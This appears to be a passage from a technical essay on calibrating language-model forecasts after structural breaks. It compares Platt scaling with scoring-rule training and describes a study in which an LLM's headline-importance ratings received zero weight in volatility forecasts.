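The shorter window is noisier between breaks. With 20 independent events a month, the noise adds only 0.0015 to the expected Brier score, and 0.0004 with the longer window. If all of a month's events depend on one cause, these figures rise to 0.03 and 0.0075. The best window depends on how often breaks come and how many independent events each month supplies. Questions that take months to resolve add a further delay.

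### Adjusting the forecasts afterwards

Recalibrating forecasts with a method such as Platt scaling takes much less compute than training a model on a proper scoring rule, and researchers can refit the correction whenever new outcomes arrive. But that correction depends only on the forecast probability, not on the evidence behind it, so a given probability gets the same correction in a crisis as in calm times.

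Suppose an untrained model forecasts 20 percent in calm conditions when 10 percent is right. A correction that multiplies the odds by 0.44 fixes this. Then a crisis begins, and the model correctly raises its forecast to 60 percent based on the news. The correction lowers that to 40 percent, which undoes part of the model's revision and adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score.

Training on a score could avoid this mistake, because the model reads the articles and can learn to lower its forecasts only in calm conditions. But if the training questions contain hardly any crises, training does little to teach this distinction. The model may then apply the same general correction as Platt scaling, but one that can't be changed without retraining the model.

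A correction fitted on old data can also cut the forecast off from the evidence completely. Mohanty asked GPT-5.6 Luna to read up to 25 headlines for each trading day and rate their importance for US shares from 0 to 100. The ratings were meant to improve forecasts of the next day's risk for two funds, one that follows the S&P 500 and one that follows the Nasdaq-100. The existing forecasts used volatility implied by option prices. For the variance of returns, the new forecast was

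h = q · exp(c + dz)

where q is the variance implied by option prices, z is the rescaled rating, and c and d are numbers fitted to 250 days in 2022. Mohanty required d to be zero or positive, on the assumption that important news should not lower risk. A second formula gave the probability of a large price move. Across two funds and two formulas, all four fitted weights came out at exactly zero.

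With d = 0, the forecast is the same whether the rating is 0 or 100. Mohanty had already paid $16.17 to collect ratings for 2023 to mid-2026, and the 856 usable ones could not affect any forecast. Even if the model had detected a crisis in those years, its rating would not have changed the forecast, although the option prices could still have reacted.

The requirement on d caused the collapse. When Mohanty dropped the requirement, all four weights became negative. For the S&P 500 fund, raising the importance rating from 50 to 100 lowered the forecast variance by 27 percent. That might be reasonable if prices already reflected the news by the close, but it would be a bad rule to use in a crisis. The new forecasts were no better than those from option prices alone. A simple count of headlines improved one of the four forecasts and made two others worse.

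This is one study of two closely related funds, and it didn't involve training the language model itself, so it doesn't show that scoring-rule training produces the same failure. Zero may not have been a bad choice for forecasting, since the ratings may have added no information beyond the option prices, but the later data could no longer show whether they did.

Mohanty recommends fitting the correction, varying the model's rating, and continuing only if the final forecast moves by a meaningful amount. This check needs no later outcomes, so the proposed test could include it before the break period. Researchers would give each copy an invented report of a major change, apply any recalibration, and see whether the final probability moves. If it doesn't, that copy can't adapt to a real break either. Researchers would still have to use the affected questions to check whether the other copies'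 probabilities move by the right amount.
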